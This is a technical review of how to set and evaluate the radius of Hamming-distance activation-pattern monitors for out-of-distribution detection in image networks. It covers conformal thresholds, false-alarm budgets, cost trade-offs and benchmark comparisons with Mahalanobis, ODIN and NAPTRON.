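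*Learning Confidence for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Neural Networks* (2018) uses misclassified held-out images as stand-ins for novel inputs and picks the threshold on the network's confidence that best separates them from correctly classified images. In all its tests, this threshold was higher than the best threshold for actual novel inputs, so it leads to more warnings than necessary. It is therefore a cautious choice for a developer who has no novel inputs to test with.

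For a Hamming monitor, this approach can lead to the opposite choice from the 2018 approach. One way to measure separation is to average the false-alarm rate and the share of errors missed. On the 2018 digit counts, the average is 19% at radius 0, 32% at radius 1 and 42% at radius 2, so the developer would choose radius 0, the exact check. The average gives one missed error as much weight as 83 false alarms, because there are 83 times as many correct answers as errors. Precision gives missed errors no direct weight, and neither weighting is likely to match how harmful each kind of mistake is.

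### A budget for false alarms

The most common approach in the wider literature is to fix the share of ordinary inputs that the detector accepts. *Outlier Synthesis via Hamiltonian Monte Carlo for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Li and Zhang, 2025) gives 95% as an example. For a Hamming monitor, the developer measures the nearest distance of each held-out input. The radius is the smallest γ for which at least 95% of these distances are γ or less. This method doesn't require novel inputs. It requires labels only if the monitor is meant to detect errors, because the developer should then use only correctly classified inputs.

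Allowing a false-alarm rate of 5% can be far too much. At that rate, a car that processes 10 images per second would produce 1,800 false alarms an hour. Sateesan and Dushku point out that many published results assume rates well above 1%, which they consider too high for safety-critical devices. Even a 1% rate would mean 360 false alarms an hour if every warning reached the driver.

The simple quantile also tends to exceed the budget on new inputs, because it fits γ to one sample. With 20 held-out inputs, accepting 95% means accepting 19, so the threshold is the 19th smallest distance. If there are no ties, a new ordinary input is equally likely to take any of the 21 places in the combined ranking. It triggers a warning if it takes one of the top two, so the false-alarm probability is 2/21, or 9.5%.

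*Conformal prediction*, a family of statistical methods built on this ranking argument, corrects the problem. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, apply it to outlier detection. If the n held-out inputs have nearest distances d₁, …, dₙ, and a new input x has distance d(x), its conformal p-value is

$$u(x) = \frac{1 + \#\{\,i : d_i \ge d(x)\,\}}{n+1}.$$

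A small p-value means that few held-out inputs were as far from the stored patterns as x. For a budget α, the monitor warns when u(x) ≤ α. This amounts to setting γ to the k-th smallest held-out distance, where

$$k = \lceil (1-\alpha)(n+1) \rceil.$$

With 999 held-out distances and an allowed false-alarm rate of 5%, k is 0.95 × 1,000 = 950, so γ is the 950th smallest distance. A new ordinary input brings the total to 1,000 distances, and its distance is equally likely to take any rank among them. The input triggers a warning only if its distance is among the 50 largest, which has probability 5%. This holds for any network and any distribution of inputs, and for a finite sample.

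If k is larger than n, no held-out distance is large enough, and the monitor can't issue any warnings while keeping the guarantee. A 5% budget requires at least 19 held-out inputs, and a 1% budget requires at least 99.

The table shows how this might look for the 999 inputs.

| Nearest distance | Held-out inputs | At this distance or farther | p-value of a new input |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 640 | 999 | 1.000 |
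| 1 | 215 | 359 | 0.360 |
| 2 | 82 | 144 | 0.145 |
| 3 | 38 | 62 | 0.063 |
| 4 | 15 | 24 | 0.025 |
| 5 | 6 | 9 | 0.010 |
| 6 | 3 | 3 | 0.004 |

The 950th smallest distance is 3, so γ = 3 and the monitor warns from distance 4. It flags 24 of the 999 held-out inputs, or 2.4%. Radius 2 would flag 6.2%, which exceeds the 5% budget, and the radius must be a whole number. For scores without ties, *Conformal Data Contamination Tests for In-distribution Data Acquisition* (2025) also gives a lower limit on the false-alarm probability, which would make that probability exactly 5% here. Bates and colleagues note that the upper limit still holds when scores are tied. A Hamming monitor therefore keeps the guarantee but may leave much of the budget unused, which would lower its detection rate.

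### What the conformal guarantee leaves open

The 5% false-alarm rate is an average over all the held-out sets the developer might have collected. If the distances in the developer's set happen to be unusually small, the radius will be too strict for as long as the monitor runs. For scores without ties, the false-alarm rate varies across held-out sets according to a Beta distribution, a standard distribution for random proportions. With 999 inputs and a 5% budget, the rate is between 3.7% and 6.4% for about 95% of held-out sets, and above 5% for nearly half.

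Novello, Dalmau and Andeol (2024), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Should Use Conformal Prediction (and Vice-versa?)*, checked this on photographs of house numbers. They drew 53 separate held-out sets of 10,000 images each, set a 10% budget on each, and measured the resulting rate on the remaining images, about 520,000. The rates scattered around 10% almost exactly as the Beta distribution predicts, with a standard deviation of about 0.3 percentage points.

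Smaller false-alarm budgets need much more data. Bates and colleagues calculate that with 1,600 held-out inputs, a 10% budget is very unlikely to give a false-alarm rate above 12%, but a 1% budget could easily give one above 1.5%. At 1%, only about 16 of the 1,600 inputs lie beyond the threshold, so a few unusual ones can move it.

A developer who wants a guarantee that holds with a stated confidence, not just on average, can choose a larger distance from the sorted list. With 999 inputs, using the 959th smallest distance instead of the 950th gives 90% confidence that the false-alarm rate is at most 5%. In the table above, the 959th smallest distance is also 3, so the stronger guarantee doesn't require a larger radius. It holds if the developer fixes the false-alarm budget in advance. For developers who compare several radii before deciding, Bates and colleagues derive a wider limit that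 covers all thresholds at once.

The ranking argument also assumes *exchangeability*, meaning that every ordering of the held-out inputs and the new one is equally likely. This holds for independent draws from one distribution but not for images from a video. If 990 held-out images show 33 traffic signs, 30 times each, they resemble one another more than they resemble an image of a new sign. Keeping one random image per sign restores exchangeability with new signs, but leaves only 33 distances, too few to guarantee a false-alarm rate of at most 1%. The guarantee also fails if conditions change, so choosing the radius on images of dry roads doesn't guarantee a false-alarm rate in snow.

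Meeting the budget does not show that a monitor detects out-of-distribution inputs, because a large enough γ meets any budget, as it did in Sateesan and Dushku's abandoned Hamming design.

### Limiting the share of false warnings

When 5% of ordinary inputs trigger false alarms, most of the monitor's warnings can still be false. If 1% of 10,000 inputs are novel and the monitor detects 80% of those, it issues 80 justified warnings and 495 false ones. Someone who has to review every warning may care more about the share of warnings that are false, whose expected value is called the false discovery rate.

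The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure limits the expected share of warnings that are false in a batch of inputs, such as the images a car recorded in one day. In a Hamming monitor, this amounts to choosing a new radius for each batch. Suppose the developer allows 20% of warnings to be false, and a batch of 1,000 images has 90 at distance 4 or more and 60 at distance 5 or more. According to the p-values in the table, about 25 of 1,000 ordinary images would be at distance 4 or more, which is 28% of the 90 and above the limit. About 10 would be at distance 5 or more, which is 17% of the 60 and within the limit. The procedure therefore flags the 60 images, as a monitor with radius 4 would.

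This limits the quantity that the 2018 procedure tries to improve, with novel inputs in place of errors, and it needs no labels. However, p-values computed from the same held-out set are dependent, as *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) explains, and many statistical procedures fail on dependent p-values. Bates and colleagues prove that Benjamini–Hochberg still works, although their proof requires a modified p-value when scores are tied. The limit again applies to the average share of false discoveries. *Everywhere Valid Bounds on False Discovery Proportions in Conformal Inference* (2026) derives simultaneous upper limits on the actual share, which should suit a developer comparing several radii on one batch.

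A car that has to react to each image immediately can't wait for a batch, so this approach is more useful for reviewing recordings.

### Separating ordinary inputs from sample novelties

Olber and colleagues use a validation set of novel images to choose the threshold γ. They try every value and keep the one that minimises the "intra-class variance" of the distances. They don't give a formula, but the classes must be the inputs on either side of the threshold, because the variance within the truly ordinary and truly novel inputs would be the same for every γ.

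Under this reading, the procedure splits the distances into two compact groups, which may not match the ordinary and novel inputs. Suppose five ordinary inputs have distances 0, 0, 1, 1 and 2, and five novel ones have 4, 5, 12, 13 and 14. Radius 2 separates them, but the novel distances are widely spread, and the average squared deviation from the group means is 9.2. With radius 5, the groups are {0, 0, 1, 1, 2, 4, 5} and {12, 13, 14}, and the average falls to 2.5. The procedure would therefore choose radius 5 and miss two of the five novel inputs. In this way, very strange examples can raise γ and make the monitor miss subtler ones. A developer with labelled examples could avoid this by counting the mistakes at each radius instead.

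Olber and colleagues also consider preferring settings that give a low threshold, which they expect to cope better if the novel inputs in operation differ from those in validation. They used this criterion to choose between the maximum and the average of each channel. It led to higher final accuracy than choosing by validation accuracy in only 6 of 16 comparisons.

Preferring a low threshold γ is reasonable for a single layer with fixed settings, where lowering γ can only increase detection. The case for it is much weaker when comparing settings, because the scale of the distances also changes. Raising the percentile from 30 to 90 brings unrelated patterns much closer together, so choosing the setting with the lower threshold favours percentile 90 even if it separates the inputs no better.

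### Maximising detection under a constraint

*Monitizer* (Azeem, Grobelna and colleagues, 2024) presents a tool that tunes monitors automatically. The user chooses a kind of novelty, such as blurred images, and a minimum accuracy on ordinary inputs, such as 70%. The tool searches for the settings that detect the most novel inputs while meeting that minimum. Its library of 19 monitors does not include a Hamming monitor, but a user can add one.

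If γ is the only setting, the novel examples don't affect the choice. Detection can't rise as γ grows, so the smallest γ that meets the minimum accuracy is always best, for every kind of novelty. This is equivalent to using a false-alarm budget, with a minimum accuracy of 70% corresponding to a budget of 30%.

Out-of-distribution examples matter when the search also covers the layer, the neurons or the cut-off. Suppose the monitor must accept at least 95% of in-distribution inputs. One layer meets this requirement at radius 2 and detects 60% of blurred images, while another meets it at radius 41 and detects 75%. Since both layers meet the false-alarm limit, the reason to prefer the second is its higher detection rate on blurred images.

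Azeem and colleagues tuned four monitors for a digit network to detect CIFAR-10 photographs, with a minimum accuracy of 70% and a random search.

| Monitor | Ordinary digits accepted | Photographs detected |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian (a normal range for each neuron) | 71% | 99% |
| ODIN | 83% | 2% |
| Box (stored ranges of neuron values) | 91% | 0% |
| Energy (a score from the network's outputs) | 97% | 17% |

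The Gaussian monitor looks far better, but it was the only one with a false-alarm rate close to the permitted 30%. Energy's rate was about 3%. A stricter threshold can only increase Energy's detection rate, so the random search probably missed better settings. The results in the table therefore depend on the luck of each search as well as on the monitors. This problem does not affect the choice of γ in a Hamming monitor, because a developer can try every plausible whole number.

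### Costs and base rates

None of these procedures takes into account how harmful a missed novel input is compared with a false alarm, or how often novel inputs occur. With estimates of both, the developer can decide for each distance whether a warning is worthwhile.

Let π be the share of inputs that are novel, and consider the inputs at distance d. Warning about them costs something only for the ordinary ones, on average (false-alarm cost) × (1 − π) × P(d | ordinary) per input. Accepting them costs (miss cost) × π × P(d | novel). Accepting is cheaper when the second amount is smaller, which gives

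$$\frac{P(d \mid \text{novel})}{P(d \mid \text{ordinary})} < \frac{\text{false-alarm cost} \times (1-\pi)}{\text{miss cost} \times \pi}.$$

Suppose 1% of 10,000 inputs are novel. Radius 1 gives a false-alarm rate of 2% and a detection rate of 80%, while radius 2 lowers the false-alarm rate to 0.6% and the detection rate to 60%. In the table, one unit of harm is the harm done by one false alarm.

| | γ = 1 | γ = 2 |
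|---|---|---|
| False alarms among 9,900 ordinary inputs | 198 | 59 |
| Misses among 100 novel inputs | 20 | 40 |
| Total cost if a miss costs 10 | 398 | 459 |
| Total cost if a miss costs 5 | 298 | 259 |

Radius 1 is better if a miss is ten times as bad as a false alarm, and radius 2 if it is five times as bad. The inequality gives the same answer. Distance 2 accounts for 20% of the novel inputs and 1.4% of the ordinary ones, a ratio of 14.3. The right-hand side is 9.9 when a miss is ten times as bad, so the monitor should warn at distance 2. It is 19.8 when a miss is five times as bad, so the monitor should accept. The two radii are equally good when a miss is about 6.9 times as bad as a false alarm.

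The 2018 procedure would favour radius 2 in both cases, because half of its warnings are justified, compared with 29% at radius 1.

The best radius depends as much on the share of novel inputs as on how bad misses and false alarms are. If only 0.1% of inputs are novel, radius 1 is the better choice only when a miss is at least about 70 times as bad as a false alarm. Many benchmarks use equal numbers of ordinary and novel images, so tuning a monitor on them gives a much stricter radius than it needs on the road.

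The inequality leads to a single radius only if the ratio rises with distance. Suppose the ratio is 15 at distance 1 and 5 at distance 2, and the right-hand side is 9.9. The monitor should then warn at distance 1 and accept at distance 2, but no choice of radius produces this behavior. The developer can still calculate the total cost for each γ and choose the γ with the lowest cost.

The main difficulty is that P(d | novel) has to be estimated from examples, and the novel inputs in operation may have quite different distances. The losses assigned to errors can also mislead if they are set per image. A scooter that stays in view for three seconds appears in 30 images, and missing some of them does little harm if the monitor warns about the others in time. Rough estimates are still useful, because the exact loss from a miss and the exact share of novel inputs don't matter if radius 1 gives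 the lowest expected loss for all plausible values.

### Measuring distances on the right inputs

A developer who measures distances on the stored inputs gets γ = 0 for any false-alarm budget, because every stored input is at distance 0 from itself. The predicted false-alarm rate is then zero, but the exact check in the traffic-sign experiment flagged a third of the validation images.

Olber and colleagues avoid this mistake by leaving out the input itself when they search for its nearest neighbour, but the distances can still be too small. If the training set has 30 images of each traffic sign, leaving out one still leaves 29 near-duplicates, so the developer would have to leave out all 30. Training also fits the network's weights to the training images. Cheng and colleagues' traffic-sign network classified 99.98% of its training images correctly but only 96.73% of the validation images,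 so its patterns for the two sets may well differ too. The developer can avoid both problems only by using inputs that played no part in training.

Held-out data can lose this advantage through repeated use. If a developer tries 50 combinations of layer and cut-off on the same held-out images, keeps the best one and then uses those images to set γ, the chosen combination probably suits these images better than new ones. The conformal guarantee also no longer applies, because it requires a score that doesn't depend on the held-out data. It is safer to use one set of images to choose the layer and cut-off, another to set γ, and a third to measure the final error rates.

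The developer must also compute the distances used to choose the radius γ the same way the deployed monitor does. A radius chosen from distances to the stored patterns of all classes can be too small for a monitor that searches only the predicted class's patterns. After retraining the network, the developer has to record the patterns and choose γ again.

### One radius per class

Cheng and colleagues use the same γ for every class. When a class has few or very varied training images, the monitor leaves more of its ordinary patterns unrecorded, so a shared radius can produce 1% false alarms for one class and 20% for another while the overall rate stays within a 5% limit. *Class-wise Thresholding for Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) proposes a separate threshold for each predicted class, which works with any detection score. A Hamming monitor already stores each class's patterns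 separately, so the main benefit of separate radii is more even false-alarm rates.

To set a separate radius for each class, the developer groups the held-out inputs by the class the network predicts and applies the false-alarm budget within each group. The conformal guarantee then holds for each predicted class, but each radius is based on far fewer distances. If 999 inputs are spread evenly over 43 traffic signs, each class has about 23. At a 5% budget, γ is then the largest of the 23 distances. If the distances have no ties, the chance that a class has a false-alarm rate above 10% is 0.9²³, or about 9%, so roughly four of the 43 classes would exceed twice the budget. With a 1% budget, no class would have enough data to set a radius.

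Separate radii are worthwhile when the classes differ by more than chance would explain. Suppose a shared radius flags 5% of ordinary inputs overall but 8 of 100 in one class. The 95% confidence interval for that class is about 4% to 15%, so its true rate could easily be 5%. If 80 of 1,000 are flagged, the interval is about 6.5% to 9.8%, and the class probably needs a larger radius. However, the radius must be a whole number, and raising it by one might lower the class's rate from 8% to 2% and miss more out-of-distribution inputs than the developer wanted. Where data are scarce, classes with similar distances can share a radius, which reduces the largest differences without setting each class's radius from a small sample.

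## Detection of novel inputs when the novelty is not known in advance

A developer might choose the radius γ for a traffic-sign monitor by testing it on photographs of animals. On the road, the novel inputs may instead be unknown signs, whose patterns could lie much closer to the stored ones, so the monitor could miss them. Testing on more animal photographs would not reveal this problem. A realistic test has to set γ using one kind of novelty and evaluate it on another.

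### The three-dataset test

*A Less Biased Evaluation of Out-of-distribution Sample Detectors* (Shafaei, Schmidt and Little, 2018) introduced OD-test, which uses one dataset to train the network, a second, of novel images, to tune the detector, and a third, of different novel images, to test it. For a Hamming monitor, a developer could train a network on handwritten digits, store its activation patterns, and choose the tolerance threshold γ that best separates held-out digits from pictures of clothing. The developer would then measure the monitor's accuracy on equal numbers of new digits and photographs, repeat the procedure for every suitable combination of datasets, and average the results.

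Shafaei and colleagues trained a network to tell a source dataset directly from one set of novel images, and it did so almost perfectly. Its average accuracy fell to 68% on novel images from a third dataset. Of the detectors they tried, those with the most freedom to adapt to the sample novelties were the most likely to look better than they were.

Choosing only a radius leaves little room for this kind of overfitting. Olber and colleagues' detector leaves more room for it, because they also use the sample novel inputs to choose the percentile, how to summarise each channel, and which layers to use.

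### The 2023 results

Olber and colleagues ran OD-test on VGG-16 and ResNet-50 with seven image datasets: MNIST, FashionMNIST, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, NotMNIST (letters in many typefaces), STL-10 (larger photographs in ten classes) and TinyImageNet (photographs in 200 classes). They report averages over 308 combinations, more than seven datasets alone can supply. The count works out if two kinds of random noise also serve as novelties, as they do in Shafaei and colleagues' version. Six datasets can be the source, and each then has eight possible novelties, which form 8 × 7 = 56 ordered pairs. CIFAR-10 and STL-10 share nine of their ten classes, so neither can be a novelty for the other, and each has only 7 × 6 = 42 pairs. The total is 4 × 56 + 2 × 42 = 308.

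The strongest competing detectors were Mahalanobis and ODIN. The Mahalanobis detector measures how far an input's activations lie from the average of the nearest class, allowing for how much the activations normally vary. ODIN changes each image slightly in the direction that raises the network's confidence, rescales the confidence, and warns if the result is still low.

| Detector | VGG-16, AUROC | VGG-16, accuracy | ResNet-50, AUROC | ResNet-50, accuracy |
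|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hamming distance, best version | 0.914 | 83.3% | 0.857 | 79.8% |
| Mahalanobis | 0.884 | 82.3% | 0.846 | 78.9% |
| ODIN | 0.865 | 78.6% | 0.856 | 77.3% |

The Hamming detector has the best figure in every column, but its two VGG-16 figures come from different versions. The AUROC comes from a version that sums the distances of nine layers, and that version's accuracy was 82.2%, slightly below Mahalanobis. The 83.3% accuracy comes from a majority vote of nine layers, which has no AUROC. Olber and colleagues call the margin considerable and put it at 3.4% for AUROC and 1.2% for accuracy on VGG-16. These are relative gains, and the absolute leads are 0.030 and one percentage point.

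Even the one-point lead is probably an overestimate, because Olber and colleagues tried 16 versions on each network, with different numbers of layers, voting schemes and selection criteria, and chose the best ones for the comparison using the same test averages. They ran the rival methods with the settings from their official implementations. Only 2 of the 16 versions were more accurate than Mahalanobis on VGG-16, and 7 of 16 were on ResNet-50. The median version was about one point behind Mahalanobis on VGG-16 and 0.4 points behind on ResNet-50. A developer picking a version without seeing the test results should therefore have expected roughly the accuracy of Mahalanobis, in much less computing time.

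The large number of combinations also makes the averages look more precise than they are. The 308 combinations contain only 46 different pairs of source and test datasets, and the networks were trained on only six source datasets. A difference of 0.001 in AUROC, such as the one between the Hamming detector and ODIN on ResNet-50, is too small to show which detector is better.

### Where the lead comes from

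The results behind these averages differ widely between training datasets. The next table gives the AUROC on VGG-16 for the version that adds up distances. The last column is for a detector that uses no trained classifier and instead measures each input's pixel distance to the nearest training image.

| Training images | Hamming distance | Mahalanobis | ODIN | Pixel distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
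| MNIST | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.981 | 0.998 |
| FashionMNIST | 0.984 | 0.986 | 0.888 | 0.986 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.836 | 0.887 | 0.915 | 0.823 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.772 | 0.682 | 0.784 | 0.781 |
| STL-10 | 0.952 | 0.910 | 0.891 | 0.668 |
| TinyImageNet | 0.929 | 0.843 | 0.749 | 0.492 |

Almost all of the Hamming detector's lead over Mahalanobis comes from CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet. On the other four datasets, the two detectors perform about equally overall, with Mahalanobis ahead on CIFAR-10 and the Hamming detector ahead on STL-10.

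The pixel column shows, more surprisingly, that comparing raw pixels works about as well as comparing activation patterns on the first four datasets. On MNIST and FashionMNIST, this is only weak evidence against activation patterns, because the novelties look so different that almost any detector finds them. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, pixel comparison left plenty of room for improvement, but activation patterns did hardly any better. They clearly help on STL-10 and TinyImageNet, where the images are larger and pixel distance does poorly.

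A good result on one network is also weak evidence that the monitor will work well on another. With STL-10 as the source, the monitor's AUROC falls from 0.952 on VGG-16 to 0.805 for its best version on ResNet-50, where ODIN reaches 0.889. ODIN outperforms the monitor on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 with both networks.

Three competing methods, Energy (a score that combines all of the network's class outputs) and its refinements ReAct and ASH, have an AUROC within 0.002 of 0.5, which is chance level, for TinyImageNet on VGG-16. On ResNet-50 they reach 0.63 to 0.71. The near-chance results look more like a fault in the set-up than a real weakness in the methods, though the published figures can't confirm this. The comparison with Mahalanobis and ODIN doesn't depend on these results.

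### When the ranking is good and the threshold is not

For TinyImageNet on VGG-16, the version that adds up distances has an AUROC of 0.929 but an accuracy of only 77.6%. Unlike AUROC, accuracy depends on the threshold, which in OD-test is set using a different kind of novel input from the one being tested.

Suppose 100 ordinary traffic signs have nearest distances of 0 (60 signs), 1 (30) and 2 (10). The developer uses 100 images of random noise as the sample novelty, all at distance 8 or more. In operation, 100 unknown signs appear at distances 2 (10 signs), 3 (40), 4 (30) and 5 (20).

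| γ | Accuracy on ordinary signs and noise | Accuracy on ordinary and unknown signs |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100% | 95% |
| 3 | 100% | 75% |
| 4 | 100% | 60% |
| 5 | 100% | 50% |

The AUROC for unknown signs is 0.995 in every row. Noise is so far from the ordinary range that every radius from 2 to 7 separates it perfectly, so the developer has no reason to prefer a radius of 2 over one of 5, even though a monitor with a radius of 5 misses every unknown sign. Sample novelties just outside the ordinary range would narrow the choice much more.

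How much accuracy did the threshold cost on TinyImageNet? Part of the answer follows from the AUROC. Let a be the accuracy at the best possible threshold, with equal numbers of ordinary and novel images. The detection rate then never exceeds the false-alarm rate by more than 2a − 1. This limits the area under the curve that plots one rate against the other, and that area is the AUROC:

$$\text{AUROC} \le 1 - 2(1-a)^2, \qquad\text{so}\qquad a \ge 1 - \sqrt{\frac{1-\text{AUROC}}{2}}.$$

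The lower limit on a also holds for averages over many tests. With an AUROC of 0.929, the best thresholds would therefore have averaged at least 81.1% accuracy. The actual thresholds averaged 77.6%, at least 3.5 points lower. The best accuracy could have been as high as 96% with the same AUROC, which would make the gap almost 19 points.

The figures alone aren't enough to narrow this range or to explain why the thresholds were poor. The most obvious possibility is that a threshold chosen for one kind of novelty works poorly on another. Two others are that Olber and colleagues' rule for splitting the distances picked a poor threshold even for the sample novelties, and that new ordinary images were farther from the stored patterns than the images used to set the threshold. Reporting the best achievable accuracy for each pair of datasets, alongside the accuracy on the sample novelties, would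 separate these explanations. The majority vote reached 81.7% on the same images, so at least some of the loss was avoidable.

Other detectors have the same problem, sometimes to a greater degree. A linear classifier on ResNet-50's class scores had an AUROC of 0.898 for TinyImageNet but an accuracy of 69.2%, at least 8 points below what it would have reached with its best thresholds. *RESCUE* (2026) describes a monitor that ranked a robot's failures well, but its threshold, set for 5% false alarms on validation data, produced an average of 26.5% over three training runs.

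One reason for poor transfer is that different kinds of novelty affect different layers of a network. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) tracked the strongest activation in each layer. Photographs of house numbers changed it even in the early layers, while images of new classes from the same kind of data changed it only in later layers. A developer who chooses layers by how well they detect house numbers may therefore choose early layers that hardly react to a new class.

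A Hamming-distance monitor cannot detect a novel input at any radius if the input switches on the same neurons as an ordinary one. *Sparsity as a Key* (2026) reports a similar case, in which novel images activate the core features of the class the network assigns to them, but more weakly than real members of that class do. If these features were single neurons, a monitor that recorded only whether each neuron was above zero would miss the difference.

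### Object detectors

Cheng and colleagues suggested in 2018 that their monitor should also work for object detectors, which draw a box around each object in an image and name its class. Olber, Radlak and colleagues built such a monitor, NAPTRON, in *Detecting Out-of-distribution Objects Using Neuron Activation Patterns* (2023). For every box the detector gets right on a training image, NAPTRON stores the activation pattern of one layer in the part of the network that classifies boxes. The score of a new box is the distance from its pattern to the nearest stored pattern of the predicted class.

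They tested three detectors in two settings. In the first, the detectors were trained on 20 classes from PASCAL VOC photographs and tested on COCO photographs, which cover 80 classes and contain 15,704 unknown objects. In the second, they were trained on four classes of objects in BDD100K road scenes, such as cars and pedestrians, and tested on all ten of its classes. The table compares NAPTRON with the best rival for each measure.

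| Detector and test | FPR@95, NAPTRON | FPR@95, best rival | AUROC, NAPTRON | AUROC, best rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN, COCO | 56.8% | 65.5% | 0.779 | 0.822 |
| RetinaNet, COCO | 60.6% | 62.0% | 0.775 | 0.772 |
| FCOS, COCO | 59.8% | 69.9% | 0.777 | 0.728 |
| Faster R-CNN, BDD100K | 76.0% | 78.4% | 0.699 | 0.725 |
| RetinaNet, BDD100K | 87.4% | 87.9% | 0.647 | 0.604 |
| FCOS, BDD100K | 77.9% | 83.0% | 0.698 | 0.707 |

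NAPTRON has the lowest FPR@95 in all six cases and the highest AUROC in three. It works with an existing detector, while most of the best competing methods require training the detector differently.

The error rates are still very high. The paper doesn't specify which class counts as positive, so 56.8% could be the share of unknown objects that the monitor accepts or the share of known objects that it flags. Neither would be acceptable for a monitor that has to work alone. The test is also easier than real operation in one respect, because it leaves out boxes that the detector draws around empty background, which a deployed monitor also has to judge.

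The distances are far larger than in the 2018 experiments. A plot for the class "bottle" in Faster R-CNN shows nearest distances from roughly 175 to 325 bits, including those of correctly detected bottles. A monitor with radius 3 would flag all of these boxes. A useful γ for this layer would be in the hundreds, far higher than a developer would reach by starting at 0 and adding one bit at a time.

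Olber and colleagues also replaced the nearest distance with the average distance to all stored patterns of the class. On Faster R-CNN and COCO, this raised the AUROC from 0.710 to 0.766 for the features entering the classifying part, and by less than 0.003 in its two later layers. The gain matters because the average needs almost no memory. If $m_j$ is the share of stored patterns with a 1 at neuron j, the average distance of a new pattern p is

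$$\bar d(p) = \sum_{j=1}^{n} |p_j - m_j| .$$

The monitor has to store only one number per neuron for each class. Switching off a neuron that is on in 95% of the stored patterns raises the average Hamming distance by 0.9, and switching off one that is on in half of them doesn't change it. The most unstable neurons are therefore left out of the average without having to be selected. The average also leaves out combinations of neurons, so if two neurons are both on in half of the stored patterns and both off in the rest, a pattern with only one of them on gets the same score as a normal one.

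The average did at least as well as the nearest distance in all three layers, which suggests that combinations carried little extra information here. This is one detector on one test, but when building a monitor for a wide layer, it is worth trying the average before storing thousands of patterns.

### The missing sweep and current rankings

No study from 2024 to 2026 appears to vary γ and report both false alarms and the detection of novel inputs. The accuracies reported in 2023 combine the two kinds of error. With equal numbers of ordinary and novel images, an accuracy of 83.3% means that the false-alarm rate and the miss rate average 16.7%. The false-alarm rate could be about 5% and the miss rate about 28%, or the reverse.

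Such a study would need little extra computation, because the nearest distances for a single layer are enough to calculate both error rates at every radius. Comparing these rates across several kinds of novelty would show whether one γ works for all of them.

Binary activation patterns also seem to be missing from published results on OpenOOD, the benchmark suite that many newer detectors use. The closest work is by Yahiaoui and colleagues, who use the Hamming distance to group similar training inputs for fully connected networks. Their anomaly score, however, counts how many neuron values fall outside the ranges recorded for a group, so their OpenOOD results don't measure how well a Hamming radius works.

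It is also unclear how far the 2023 results extend to newer architectures. Henzinger and colleagues regard on/off patterns as specific to ReLU, which both VGG-16 and ResNet-50 use. Göring and colleagues' results for GELU and SiLU, which many transformers use, make the method plausible for those models, but the results come only from ordinary images.

Later work has left the 2023 rankings mainly of historical interest. *Neuron Activation Coverage* (Liu, Tian and colleagues, 2023) reported beating 21 earlier methods on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. Its method describes a neuron's state by its output and its influence on the network's decision, and measures which states ordinary data produce. *Revisiting Neural Activation Coverage for Uncertainty Estimation* (Franke, Förster and colleagues, 2026) extended the idea to networks that predict numbers.

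Recent comparisons differ on which detector is best. *ICONIC-444* (2026), a collection of 3.1 million images for testing detectors on tasks such as industrial sorting, concludes that the best choice depends heavily on the task. On its images, ordinary and novel inputs produced largely overlapping activation levels, and ReAct gave little improvement. Three detectors that use the structure of a network's internal features remained effective, including KNN, the nearest-neighbour search on actual neuron values, and ViM, which uses the part of an input's features that lies outside the main directions of the training data.

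An effective detector can still be good at one kind of novelty and poor at another. *Activation Subspaces for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) lists results for ViM on a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, with the threshold set to accept 95% of ordinary images. ViM missed 15% of texture images but 83% of photographs of places.

KNN would be the most informative method to compare with a Hamming monitor, since both search for the nearest training example and the main difference is that KNN uses the neurons' values while the monitor keeps only one bit per neuron. Olber and colleagues' 2023 comparison included nearest-neighbour searches on pixels and on the features of separately trained autoencoders, but not on the values of the classifier's own layers, so it can't show how much detection performance is lost by reducing those values to bits.

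## Other ways to loosen an exact check

A Hamming monitor with radius 2 lets any two neurons flip, even two that no ordinary image would flip. Other monitors are more selective. One keeps the on/off bits and computes which of them a small change to the input could flip. The others record a range of values for each neuron, so they can also detect a value of 190 where the training images produced 1.9.

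### Freeing only the bits that a small change can flip

Cheng developed the method in *Provably-Robust Runtime Monitoring of Neuron Activation Patterns* after trying monitors on a laboratory race track, where slight changes in lighting caused too many false alarms. Enlarging the accepted set with validation images, which is how a developer would normally set γ, did not solve the problem.

For each training image, the method calculates how far every monitored neuron could move if each value at some earlier layer changed by at most Δ. That layer can be the image itself, in which case Δ limits the change to each pixel. The simplest calculation is interval bound propagation, which takes the worst case for each neuron separately. If the changes occur in the layer just before, a neuron with weights w₁, …, wₙ and sum s stays within

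$$\Big[\,s-\Delta\sum_j |w_j|,\;\; s+\Delta\sum_j |w_j|\,\Big].$$

For an earlier layer, the program repeats the calculation layer by layer. A stored bit becomes free, as with the unstable neurons described earlier, only if the final range crosses the cut-off.

Suppose three neurons receive the values 1 and 2 from the layer before, and the cut-off is zero.

| Neuron | Weights | Constant | Sum | Range for Δ = 0.1 | Range for Δ = 0.4 |
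|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 1 | 0 | 3 | 2.8 to 3.2 | 2.2 to 3.8 |
| 2 | 2, −1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | −0.2 to 0.4 | −1.1 to 1.3 |
| 3 | −1, 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.65 to −0.35 | −1.1 to 0.1 |

The image's pattern is 110. With Δ = 0.1, only the second neuron can flip, so the monitor stores 1-0 and accepts 110 and 100. A monitor with radius 1 would also accept 010 and 111.

With Δ = 0.4, the third bit becomes free too, and the monitor accepts 110, 100, 111 and 101. This is as many patterns as at radius 1, but the set is different. It includes 101, which is two bits from the stored pattern, and excludes 010, which is one bit away but would require the first neuron to drop from 3 to 0.

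One of the four patterns, 111, is still accepted needlessly: no permitted change produces it, because any change that turns the third neuron on turns the second one off. Interval bounds can't rule it out because they treat each neuron separately. The paper mentions tighter calculations, but Cheng's implementation uses the simple one. Over many layers the bounds can become very loose. If they leave 14 of 40 bits free, a single training image adds 16,384 patterns to the accepted set, more than the 10,701 it would add at radius 3.

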